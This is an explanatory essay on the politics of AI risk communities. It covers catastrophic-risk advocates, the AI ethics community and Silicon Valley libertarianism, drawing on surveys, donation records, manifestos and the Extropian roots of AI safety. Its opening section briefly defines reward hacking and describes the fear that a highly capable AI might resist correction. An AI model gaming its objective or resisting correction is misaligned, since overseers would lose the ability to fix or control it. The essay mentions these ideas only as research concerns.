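# The politics of AI risk communities: Silicon Valley libertarians, catastrophic-risk advocates and civil-rights advocates

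## The two communities and what it means to place them politically

Journalists and researchers commonly sort people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) into two communities. Catastrophic-risk advocates worry mainly that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and they often call their field "AI safety". The AI ethics community worries mainly about harm that AI systems do now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Commentators link catastrophic-risk advocates with Silicon Valley, the center of the American technology industry, and with libertarianism, the view that government should stay small to protect individual liberty and free markets. They link the AI ethics community with civil rights and the political left.

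### Catastrophic-risk advocates

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) defines the "control problem" as the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want, given that nobody can describe those wants in enough detail to rule out every misreading. A misreading is a nuisance in a weak system, but catastrophic-risk advocates fear the same fault in a system more capable than its makers, which might resist correction and leave people no chance to try again.

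Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field of AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that superhuman AI could threaten human existence. In 2016, the technical agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into engineering tasks. These included preventing "reward hacking", where a system scores well without doing the job, and developing "scalable oversight", which would let people supervise a system whose work they cannot easily check.

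Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and founded the website LessWrong, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. The rationalists, the community around that site, study how to reason well and were early to worry about advanced AI. Many are also involved in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find how to do the most good. Effective altruists arrive at AI risk by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. A one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction amounts, in expectation, to about eight million deaths among people now alive, and enormously more if future generations count.

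Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, rests on giving moral weight to future people. Bristow and colleagues define it more loosely, as the view that a person alive in the far future deserves the same weight as a person alive today. Someone could hold the second view without the first, for example because they doubt that anyone now can steer events a thousand years away.

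Concern about extinction has spread well past these circles. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, hundreds of AI researchers and prominent thinkers signed it. Others who share the concern work inside the companies that build the most capable models, which divides the community. Gage's *AI Factions*, a 2026 guide to six factions in American AI politics, notes that some advocates consider the AI company Anthropic hypocritical and others see it as their best hope.

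Most of the philanthropic money comes from a handful of technology fortunes. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Coefficient Giving as by far the largest funder, at about $400 million in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's funds. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, is second at about $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses from public information, and some money may be counted more than once. The source of a fortune is an unreliable guide to the donor's politics. Tallinn made his in technology, but his priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches.

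### The AI ethics community

When an AI system goes wrong, catastrophic-risk researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while AI ethics researchers tend to blame the institutions around the system. Suppose a company that has mostly hired men trains a hiring program on its own past decisions. The program may learn to favor men. Researchers call this algorithmic bias, a pattern in a system's behavior that disproportionately favors or disfavors particular people or groups. A better objective might fix the program, but the ethics researcher will also ask who chose to automate hiring, whose past judgments are in the data, and what recourse a rejected applicant has.

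Roytburg and Miller write that the field draws on applied ethics, the social study of science and technology, and critical theory, which studies how power shapes institutions and ideas. Its watchwords are fairness, accountability and transparency.

The civil-rights strand of the community treats biased or unaccountable systems as violations of the rights of racial minorities, women and other disadvantaged groups. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, warns that unchecked AI can amplify racism, sexism and ableism and "threaten civil rights". The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) has a related but wider program. It holds that research should start from the communities that technology affects most, and that AI "is not inevitable". Timnit Gebru launched DAIR in December 2021, a year after Google ousted her from her job co-leading its Ethical AI team (DAIR, *Timnit Gebru Launches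 Independent AI Research Institute*, 2021). The AI Now Institute works on policy, including the effects of AI on labor, climate and government.

Large American foundations pay for much of this. Ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar, formed a coalition in October 2025 and committed $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) describes Ford as known for social-justice work and MacArthur as a leading backer of climate and criminal-justice reform. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the coalition's first pooled grants, made in May 2026, which included $500,000 each for DAIR, AI Now and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties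 group.

Spread evenly, the coalition's money would come to $100 million a year, a quarter of what Coefficient Giving alone put into AI safety in 2025. The comparison is rough because the foundations' total also covers education, the arts and security, and others also support AI ethics work. AI ethics researchers often complain of an imbalance in resources, but Bristow and colleagues note that some on the other side dispute that it exists.

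### Left, right and libertarian

In American politics, the left (mostly Democrats) favors government action to reduce inequality, protect minorities and restrain business. The right (mostly Republicans) favors lower taxes, lighter regulation and, for many of its voters, traditional social values. "Liberal" in American usage means left of center and is often confused with "classical liberal," which means something close to libertarian.

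Libertarians fit poorly on the left-right scale because they tend to side with the right on taxes and business and with the left on personal freedoms. Their position on AI is fairly definite. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, cites the writer Adam Thierer, who argues for "permissionless innovation," in which developers need no prior approval and government only enforces existing laws and helps industry regulate itself.

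Most of the evidence about either community's politics is American, as are the largest funders and the political parties in question. A European liberal or a British Conservative would not have the same position on this scale as their American counterpart, so findings about American advocates may not hold for their colleagues elsewhere.

### Four senses of "political alignment"

A claim that some group "is libertarian" or "is on the left" can be about how its members describe themselves, which a survey can test. It can be about the policies they want, which appear in bills, open letters and treaty drafts. People also use such labels for the company a group keeps: who funds it, and who votes or campaigns beside it. And they use them for ancestry, meaning the thinkers and movements from which the group's ideas descend. A finding in one of these senses does not settle the others. (AI researchers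 use "alignment" in an unrelated technical sense, for the degree to which a system does what people want.)

Yudkowsky is an example of how much the four can differ. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) counts himself among "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after Robert Heinlein, a science-fiction novelist whom many libertarians admire. His intellectual ancestry matches the label: the essay opens with a lesson he learned in childhood from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, that all tax revenue ultimately rests on the threat of a gun. Yet he wants a law against further increases in AI capability, and few proposals in technology policy would require more state power. Under a treaty his organization has drafted, the expensive chips that train and run large models would sit in a limited number of data centers and operate only under international supervision. If a country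 defied the ban and diplomacy failed, the signatories would be ready to destroy the offending data center with conventional weapons.

He also writes that politicians who were proposing a national ban on new data centers asked his opinion, and that he told them a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data center abroad. They later added limits on exporting chips. Gage's guide attributes the campaign against data centers mainly to the AI populists, campaigners mostly on the left who see AI as a question of corporate power.

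Yudkowsky considers his position consistent with his libertarian principles. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would leave the matter to them and the company. If it endangers bystanders, he would let cities or countries set their own rules. If it could kill people on the other side of the planet, he thinks it calls for a treaty. A LessWrong post by another self-described libertarian, *Who is advocating for regulations?*, reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds. Libertarians who judge policies by their consequences usually oppose regulation because it slows technical progress and growth, but those who expect a particular kind of progress to kill everyone would want to slow it. The argument has less force for libertarians who object to state coercion regardless of its results.

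According to the same post, most of the policy and communications people its author knows in the wider community are liberal, apolitical or hard to label, while the libertarians among them tend to be more pessimistic about humanity's chances. One person's acquaintances are weak evidence, and a commenter pointed out that a selection effect could also produce this pattern. Libertarians start out hostile to regulation, so only the most pessimistic of them will come to support it. Among supporters of regulation, libertarians will therefore look unusually pessimistic even if the two traits are unrelated in the general population. Any sample of people who already back AI regulation has this problem.

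People who share a political label can also support very different policies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, is a self-described classical liberal who "opposes literally almost all AI regulation", according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*. The same article notes that he joined Ben Buchanan, a counterpart from the Biden administration, in calling for guardrails against catastrophic risk. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that government authorize private bodies to certify the most advanced developers. Companies could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Yudkowsky, who claims the same small-government tradition as Ball, instead calls for a treaty.

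### What people mean by "safety"

Both communities want AI to be safe, but the meaning of "safety" is disputed. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* dates the phrase "AI safety" to the mid-2010s, when it referred to the danger that a machine might turn against humanity. As companies and police forces began to use AI, ethics researchers warned about bias. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, developers added "guardrails" to limit false or hateful output. Elon Musk then led an effort to give "safety" nearly the opposite meaning, the removal of guardrails that he and his allies believed taught AI to lie for the sake of political correctness.

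Gage's 2026 guide sorts the meanings of "safety" by faction. For catastrophic-risk advocates it means preventing extinction, for the AI ethics community freedom from bias and discrimination, and for President Trump's populist supporters protecting children. The tech right (investors, founders and officials who support both fast AI development and Republican politics) regards talk of safety as a disguise for regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to shut out competitors. A poll question about whether AI safety matters therefore reveals little about which camp a respondent belongs to unless it specifies the kind of safety.

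Researchers also switch between meanings of "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish a broad conception, which includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, from a narrow one that is mainly about catastrophe. They argue that many in the field would endorse the broad conception if asked, but work by the narrow one. Wikipedia's article on AI safety similarly defines the field as the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harms, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks.

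Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the broad conception of safety, partly because the boundary of a field affects who gets invited to advise governments. They concede that it leaves out questions that are not simply about reducing harm, such as who may legitimately hold power over AI and what a company owes to someone its system has wronged. Those questions are central to the AI ethics community, so even a broad definition of safety would not cover all of its work.

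### Whether there are two camps at all

An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models and started a public argument between the two groups. Writing afterwards, Bristow and colleagues call the split a "false binary". They describe a caricature in which one side cares mainly about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and believes the hype about AI, while the other cares mainly about present social harms, sees their causes as social and rejects the hype.

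People differ on whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, whether AI companies have too much power and whether anyone can still change the technology's course. Their answers may correlate with the two camps, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither.

Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that some of the division is real. The camps disagree sharply about how likely AI is to escape human control, and their values differ. Catastrophic-risk research mostly expresses utilitarian values, which seek the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations. AI ethics research gives priority to those who are worst off now. That priority fits easily with the American left, but utilitarianism has no fixed place on the political scale, which may be one reason observers call the catastrophic-risk camp "libertarian". The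 two groups also seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller classed 83.1 percent of the co-authorship links they studied as falling within one field or the other. That figure does not show that the caricature is accurate, because people can hold overlapping opinions and still rarely write papers together.

The most direct challenge to the political labels is that the division over AI cuts across left and right. Bristow and colleagues point out that both sides of American politics include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not. In 2024 they judged that the dispute had not become entirely partisan, but feared that it might. They also list groups that the two-camp picture leaves out, including accelerationists (who want AI developed as fast as possible), open-source programmers, security professionals, large technology companies and, as a separate group,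 libertarians.

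## Silicon Valley libertarianism and who holds it

### The Californian Ideology

The best-known account of Silicon Valley's libertarianism long predates the argument over AI. *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) describes the outlook of a loose alliance of West Coast writers, hackers, artists and capitalists. Barbrook and Cameron, two British media scholars, thought this outlook joined two groups that had been enemies in 1969, when Governor Ronald Reagan sent armed police against hippies occupying a park in Berkeley. The hippies contributed a belief in personal freedom and a distrust of authority, and the business world contributed a belief in free markets. In their account, the two were held together by technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change whatever people decide, because people who expected computers to bring freedom anyway didn't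 have to settle whether that meant freedom from corporations or freedom for them.

In the left-wing version, everyone would speak without censorship in an "electronic agora", and volunteers sharing their work would displace big business and big government. In the right-wing version, entrepreneurs would compete in an electronic marketplace and the state would wither away. Barbrook and Cameron thought the right-wing version was winning by 1995. *Wired*, the magazine of the new industry, was promoting the ideas of Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House. Its readers were well-paid engineers and media workers on short contracts, who had a lot of freedom at work but little security.

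Barbrook and Cameron mainly objected that the state had paid for much of the technology that supposedly proved the state unnecessary. A British government grant of £17,470 made possible the Difference Engine, an early mechanical computer. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the US Defense Department asked for one, and federal money sustained the internet for its first twenty years. In the version of the essay on nettime, an early mailing list, they add Minitel, a network that the French state launched in 1981 by giving away terminals.

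Barbrook and Cameron also had a moral objection. The Californians liked to invoke Thomas Jefferson, who wrote about liberty while owning nearly 200 slaves. The two writers feared that a network built for affluent white professionals would likewise exclude poor black and Hispanic Californians. AI ethics researchers now make a similar complaint about who benefits from AI and who is harmed by it.

The essay is a polemic, and its evidence comes from magazines, books and gurus' statements. Barbrook discussed its debt to Marx and Engels' *The German Ideology* when the media scholar Nathan Schneider interviewed him in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023). Louis Rossetto, the publisher of *Wired*, replied to the essay that Barbrook and his co-author knew nothing about economics.

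A more recent criticism from inside the industry, American Affairs' *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (2025), argues that technologists were never libertarian in a strict sense. It contrasts the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank whose stated goal is individual liberty, with the Institute for Progress, a think tank close to the technology industry that wants faster scientific and industrial progress. Both may oppose the same regulation, but the Institute for Progress would keep a rule or government program that sped up progress.

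### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the early browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has embraced the label "Californian ideology", which Barbrook and Cameron meant as an insult. He told *The New York Times* that the ideology was "real and correct", according to *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (Schneider, 2025).

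Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) sets out his creed in a long series of statements, most of which begin "We believe". It ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes the free-market economists Friedrich Hayek, Ludwig von Mises and Milton Friedman, and John Galt, the hero of a novel by Ayn Rand. The list also includes Rossetto and Kevin Kelly, who was the executive editor of *Wired* when Barbrook and Cameron attacked the magazine.

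Andreessen calls his position accelerationism, the deliberate speeding up of technological development. He thinks technology and markets form a loop in which markets reward inventions that lower prices, lower prices free up money and labor, and some of that money and labor goes into further inventions. He calls this loop the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. Two of his "patron saints" are pseudonymous accounts from "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, an online movement whose name plays on effective altruism. Vice called e/acc an obscure ideology that had taken hold in some tech circles.

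Andreessen calls techno-optimism a "material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and says that some of its adherents are on the left. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejects that description, which is hard to reconcile with the manifesto's list of enemies, including statism, collectivism and socialism. Andreessen also opposes universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into animals farmed by the state.

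Still, the manifesto favors growth more consistently than it favors small government, and a strict libertarian would dislike parts of it. Andreessen sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, wants America and its allies to be militarily strong, and praises President Nixon's plan for 1,000 nuclear power plants.

### The case against slowing AI

One premise of Andreessen's case against restraint is that everything good depends on growth, and growth depends on technology. Growth has only three sources, he writes: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, which leaves technology. Even if this is right, it supports technology in general, not developing every technology as fast as possible. A country could delay the most powerful AI models while continuing to build reactors,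 vaccines and ordinary software.

Marc Andreessen's argument therefore needs AI to be special, and he describes it as a universal problem solver, says that more intelligence makes everything better, and claims that "all the machines work for us". Catastrophic-risk advocates agree with much of this. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), optimists and people who want a pause both expect AI to decide civilization's fate, while a separate group of critics, many of them academics, dismisses both views as hype. Catastrophic-risk advocates disagree with Andreessen about the control problem. They doubt that the machines will work for us, which he assumes without argument. An AI ethics researcher would more likely ask which people the machines will work for.

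His most quoted premise is that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, so people will die because of any slowdown. He calls those deaths "a form of murder". This equates failing to build something with killing, and by that standard anyone who spends money on something other than medical research is also guilty. The larger problem is that he leaves out the deaths AI could cause.

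Suppose that delaying AI by a year means two million people die whom AI medicine would have saved. If the extra year lets researchers cut the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand, it saves eight million people in expectation, and the delay is justified. If it cuts the chance by only one in ten thousand, it saves 800,000, and Andreessen is right to oppose the delay. These figures are invented, but they show that the dispute depends on how large the risk is and whether delay reduces it, and Andreessen discusses neither.

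Andreessen's case for markets follows Hayek in arguing that the people closest to a transaction know things that no central authority can, and that prices pass this knowledge on. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its value, with the rest going to society. But prices reflect what buyers and sellers want and leave out harm to third parties, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased program, or everyone on Earth if the catastrophic-risk advocates are right. Economists call such harms externalities, and many who admire Hayek accept them as a reason for regulation. The Nordhaus estimate doesn't answer this objection because it covers only how a technology's benefits are divided, not how large its harms are.

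Andreessen also criticizes the Precautionary Principle, the rule that people should hold back a new activity until they have good evidence that it is safe. He says it would have stopped almost all progress since the discovery of fire, and he blames it for the failure to build more nuclear power plants. The nuclear example partly supports him, because the unbuilt plants would have displaced fossil fuels. Fire is a weaker precedent. People learned to handle it through accidents that destroyed houses and even cities, and the survivors adapted, whereas catastrophic-risk advocates fear an accident that leaves no survivors to learn from it. Governments also control enriched uranium closely instead of leaving it to the market, because some mistakes with it would be too destructive to learn from.

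Last, Andreessen attributes disagreement with him to a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" under names that include "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "sustainability", and he traces many of its ideas to Communism. This puts catastrophic-risk advocates and civil-rights advocates on the same list of enemies, although they often regard each other as opponents. The Communist origin fits Eliezer Yudkowsky badly, since he reached his proposed treaty from small-government premises. Even a correct account of where these ideas came from would not show that they are false.

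A writer at 404 Media who says they like technology called the opponent described in the manifesto a straw man. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism*, complained that Andreessen cites 56 allies and nobody who disagrees. Others welcomed the manifesto, including the economist Noah Smith, who endorsed it in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* as a cure for the gloom of the 2010s but noted a few disagreements. Andreessen's firm was still promoting the manifesto on January 1, 2026, when it reissued a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the text.

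### What technology founders believe

Manifestos show what a few prominent people think. In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Malhotra (2023) distinguishes between studying the Valley's politics by reading its intellectuals and by asking its business leaders about ordinary political disputes. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) took the second approach in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, which reports four surveys, including the two largest political surveys of American economic elites up to that time.

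For the main survey, in February 2017, the researchers emailed 4,245 founders and chief executives drawn at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of these, 691 (16 percent) responded, and the researchers excluded 88 who were neither US citizens nor residents. Most respondents were millionaires, and their companies had together raised more than $19.6 billion.

In the same week, they surveyed 1,152 political donors, with extra weight on the top 1 percent of givers, and 1,636 members of the public. They had registered their predictions in advance. For each group, they averaged the answers into four scales running from 0 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal).

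The founders were mostly Democrats. In the 2016 election, 75.2 percent supported Hillary Clinton and 8.8 percent Donald Trump. On social issues they were as liberal as Democratic donors, with 96 percent supporting same-sex marriage and 82 percent gun control. Only Democratic donors matched their support for globalization. Of the founders, 87 percent favored free trade agreements and 56 percent favored more immigration. They also resembled Democratic donors on redistribution. Some 83 percent supported higher taxes on people who make over $1 million a year, and 82 percent wanted universal health care even if it meant raising taxes.

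The exception was regulation, on which the founders came within 0.05 points of Republican donors and were more conservative than ordinary Republicans. About 82 percent of the founders thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 percent wanted labor unions to lose influence, compared with 18 percent of Democratic donors.

Broockman and colleagues tested libertarianism by asking people whether they would like a society in which government provided only defense and police and otherwise left them alone to earn what they could. They also asked whether people favored tight regulation of business, taxing the wealthy to fund social programs, both or neither. The table shows the main answers, omitting the few respondents who wanted regulation without redistribution.

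| Group | Agree with the minimal-state statement | Redistribute but don't tightly regulate | Redistribute and regulate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 23.5% | 60.1% | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 5.1% | 34.7% | 62.6% | 1.5% |
| Republican donors | 68.4% | 20.9% | 2.8% | 74.7% |
| Democrats in the public | 43.8% | 36.3% | 53.8% | 3.9% |
| Republicans in the public | 62.5% | 34.5% | 28.8% | 27.4% |

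Malhotra's summary, that over 75 percent of founders rejected libertarian ideology, comes from the first column. He calls the typical founder a "liberal-tarian", meaning liberal on taxes and social issues but strongly opposed to regulation. (Yudkowsky uses nearly the same word for himself, but he means an older kind of science-fiction libertarian.) In an interview in *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’* (Gelfand, 2020), Malhotra said founders want markets to operate freely and government to redistribute income afterwards.

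American Affairs puts too much weight on the finding that founders agreed with the minimal-state statement less often than ordinary Democrats did. Nearly 44 percent of ordinary Democrats endorsed it, yet fewer than 4 percent of them chose "neither" when they saw all four combinations. Many people will agree with an appealing sentence about being left alone and still want most of what government does.

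The founders answered more consistently, and about a fifth to a quarter of them took the libertarian side on each question. By the second measure, they were about five times as likely as ordinary Democrats to be economic libertarians. Libertarians were a minority in the industry, but a larger one than among other Democratic-leaning groups.

How much the libertarian label matters depends on the policy. A reader commenting on Malhotra's essay said that these founders sound like libertarians who are willing to pay their taxes. That willingness is central to debates over health care and welfare, but the debate over AI is mainly about regulation, and nearly 80 percent of founders said that government should not tightly regulate business. A founder who votes for Democrats and supports a better-funded welfare state may therefore oppose an AI safety law as firmly as a libertarian would, though the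 survey did not ask about such a law.

### Self-interest or conviction

Broockman and colleagues accept that founders dislike regulation partly because it costs them money, and tried to find out whether self-interest is the whole explanation. They asked half of each sample whether it is fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand is high. Among founders, 93 percent said yes, compared with 43 percent of ordinary Democrats and 51 percent of ordinary Republicans. The other half read about florists who raise prices on holidays. Founders have no financial stake in florists' prices, but 96 percent of them approved of the increases, while majorities of both parties' supporters thought them unfair.

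Other comparisons gave similar results. Founders were more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance, and oil and gas, and the gap was not significantly wider for technology products. The researchers added that test at a reviewer's suggestion and had not registered it in advance. Founders wanted public-sector unions to lose influence (72 percent) about as often as private-sector unions (76 percent), although public-sector unions cannot organize founders' employees.

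In March 2018 the team surveyed undergraduates at Stanford University, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. Among computer science majors, 57 percent chose redistribution without tight regulation, close to the founders' 60 percent. These students did not own companies, so their answers suggest that ownership is not the only reason founders dislike regulation. The team also surveyed biology majors to check whether science students at Stanford generally held this view. Only 39 percent chose it, close to the figure for ordinary Democrats.

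The comparison suggests that computing attracts people who already like markets, or that studying it leads people to like them, before they have companies to protect. It doesn't rule out self-interest, since students can anticipate their careers. Broockman and colleagues reply that self-interested students who expect to be rich should oppose taxes on the rich, but these students supported such taxes.

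On labor unions, however, the computer science majors resembled other Democrats rather than the founders. Founders may become hostile to unions later, through the experience of employing people, which makes it hard to tell whether their hostility comes from self-interest or conviction.

Greg Ferenstein, the journalist on the team, instead argues in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics* that optimism about the future unites the founders' views. About 80 percent of them would put economic growth ahead of policies that ensured equality but slowed growth. He writes that many also see government as essential to innovation, through research and education. Their optimism is close to Andreessen's faith in progress, but they are much less hostile to the state than he is.

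### The move to the right after 2020

The founders surveyed in 2017 answered just after the Obama years, when Democrats courted their industry. Relations soured under President Biden, whose administration brought an antitrust case against Google. Malhotra suggested in 2023 that technology leaders had also moved right on pandemic lockdowns, racial equity and free speech, but said he had no survey evidence for this. The evidence since then is mostly donations and endorsements, which show whom people support more clearly than what they believe.

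A *Washington Post* analysis of giving by the 100 richest Americans found that many technology magnates backed Republicans in 2024 (summarized in FlowingData, 2025). The Post attributed this to their often libertarian ideals, their companies' interests, and Trump's promises on cryptocurrency and AI regulation. The investor David Sacks held a San Francisco fundraiser that June that raised $12 million for Trump, a campaign official told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in*, 2024). Elon Musk had spent more than $75 million on Trump and other Republicans by late October (Jones, 2024, *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics*).

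Andreessen, for years a Democrat, endorsed Trump in July 2024. According to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024), his "final straw" was a proposal by Biden's Treasury to tax unrealized gains at 25 percent a year for people with more than $100 million. Unrealized gains are increases in the value of assets that the owner has not sold. Andreessen argued that founders whose wealth was all in their companies would have to sell part of their stake every year to pay the tax. A founder could support higher income taxes, as most founders did in 2017, and still object to this one.

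Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right* adds that technology valuations fell in 2022, which made taxes and regulation matter more to companies than they had during the boom. American Affairs disputes that there was a shift, arguing that founders had never agreed with Democrats about regulation. On that account, founders' opinions stayed much the same, but the issues that divided them from Democrats became more important.

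The newspapers' "Silicon Valley realignment" was also far from complete. In *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted*, Brice and Rapp (2024) examined federal records from 2020 to September 2024. The two largest donors among the Valley figures they covered were Reid Hoffman and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is the largest behind catastrophic-risk work. Each had given more than $55 million to Democrats. Peter Thiel, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz followed on the Republican side. The records omit money that donors route through nonprofits and groups that hide their sources, so the true totals could differ.

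Venture capitalists split as well. More than 800 signed a pledge supporting Kamala Harris, according to VCs for Kamala (2024), the group that organized it. Fortune (2024) reported that even at Andreessen Horowitz, one general partner, John O'Farrell, disagreed with the firm's two founders and backed Harris.

The broadest data come from Reilly Steel, a law professor at Columbia, who used political donations to estimate the ideology of 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 American companies. Between 2001 and 2022 the share of conservatives fell from about half to 35 percent, and the share of liberals rose to 45 percent, largely because new directors and executives replaced those who left. The technology industry moved considerably to the left. Steel later extended the data through 2024 and found that the leftward drift had leveled off but not reversed.

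The average dollar from these executives, however, still went to the right, so they look conservative when measured by dollars but centrist when each person is counted once. Steel's dollar figures combine all industries, but the choice between counting people and counting dollars also matters in technology, where Musk alone can outweigh thousands of small donors.

### The employees who did not follow

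Most technology workers stayed with the Democrats. Jones found that staff at Musk's own companies X, Tesla and SpaceX gave overwhelmingly to Democrats in 2024, mostly in small amounts. ThePrint reported that Meta employees and their families had given $835,000 to Harris and $25,000 to Trump. Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris* described the same pattern at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. These figures leave out employees who did not donate, who may be less partisan.

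Tech employees also moved slightly to the right. Pardes and Burke (2022), in *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, found that workers at four large technology companies gave conservatives a larger share of their midterm donations than before. According to Riccardi (2025), in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley, moved 8 points toward Trump in 2024, in line with California as a whole, but still voted for Harris by 68 to 28 percent. Biden had won more than 72 percent there in 2020, as The New York Review of Books noted. The county's voters include teachers and nurses as well as engineers, but the 2024 result makes a mass shift to the right among tech workers unlikely.

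Employees have still lost influence. Schneider recalls that during Trump's first term, technology workers staged walkouts and forced their employers to drop some contracts for surveillance, military and immigration work. When Google staff protested against immigration restrictions in 2017, a co-founder and the chief executive joined them. At a march against Trump and Musk in San Jose in April 2025, Riccardi saw no technology executives, and the tech worker who led the crowd with a bullhorn would not give his full name.

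## The libertarian roots of catastrophic-risk advocacy

Catastrophic-risk advocates are connected to libertarianism by more than their location in Silicon Valley. In the 1990s, several of the thinkers who later established AI risk as a field debated one another on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who distrusted government. Their ideas spread to a nonprofit, then a website, then a much larger philanthropic movement, and lost much of their libertarian politics in the process.

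### The Extropians

The Extropians took their name from "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy, which is the tendency of things to run down. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to escape the limits of the human body, above all aging and death. The Observer (1995) summed up the future they promised as space travel, immortality and an end to "the evils of big government and cellulite".

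Their leader was Max More, an Englishman who ran the Extropy Institute. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) set out five principles, the last of which was "spontaneous order", order that arises when many people make their own choices and nobody plans the result. More's main example was markets. Like Hayek, he thought prices carry more information than any group of experts could gather. He hoped society would leave democracy behind, along with feudalism and authoritarianism, for "a polycentric system of distributed power". His reading list included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues that private firms could supply even police and courts.

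More accused "apocalyptic environmentalism" of hallucinating catastrophe and trying to strangle progress. Accelerationists now say something similar about catastrophic-risk advocates. Writing about people who experiment on themselves, with drugs or implants for example, he also promised to resist any state that imposed its own judgment of what was safe. Elsewhere, though, he favored "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies". These positions would fit Yudkowsky's distinction between risks to willing customers and risks to bystanders, but More left little room for that distinction because he also rejected coercion for the "good of the whole".

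Two years later, More (1998) softened his position in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, which replaced spontaneous order with "open society" and described law and government as means to happiness and progress. He wrote that Extropians should favor whichever laws best kept society open and improving, though he remained skeptical of coercive solutions. This moved him toward the libertarians who judge laws by their consequences and can therefore come to accept a particular law.

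Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson all took part in the Extropians' mailing list. So did Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, whose work on digital money contributed to cryptocurrency. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, an archive covering about eight years holds 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people, on subjects including nanotechnology, Mars, morality and AI. The list had so many writers that taking part in it is poor evidence that someone accepted More's politics.

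The later AI risk community clearly took some of its expectations and habits from the list. Its members expected machines to surpass people, perhaps within their lifetimes. They were willing to follow an argument to a strange conclusion, and they liked decision theory and game theory, which More had recommended as guides to action. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also argue that this inheritance includes eugenics, which is a separate charge from libertarianism.

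### The Singularity Institute and Peter Thiel's money

In 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became MIRI in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The "singularity" is a hoped-for or feared moment when machines begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) recounts that Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring it about sooner. He then became convinced that an AI would be safe only if its makers deliberately gave it goals compatible with human survival. He called such a system "Friendly AI".

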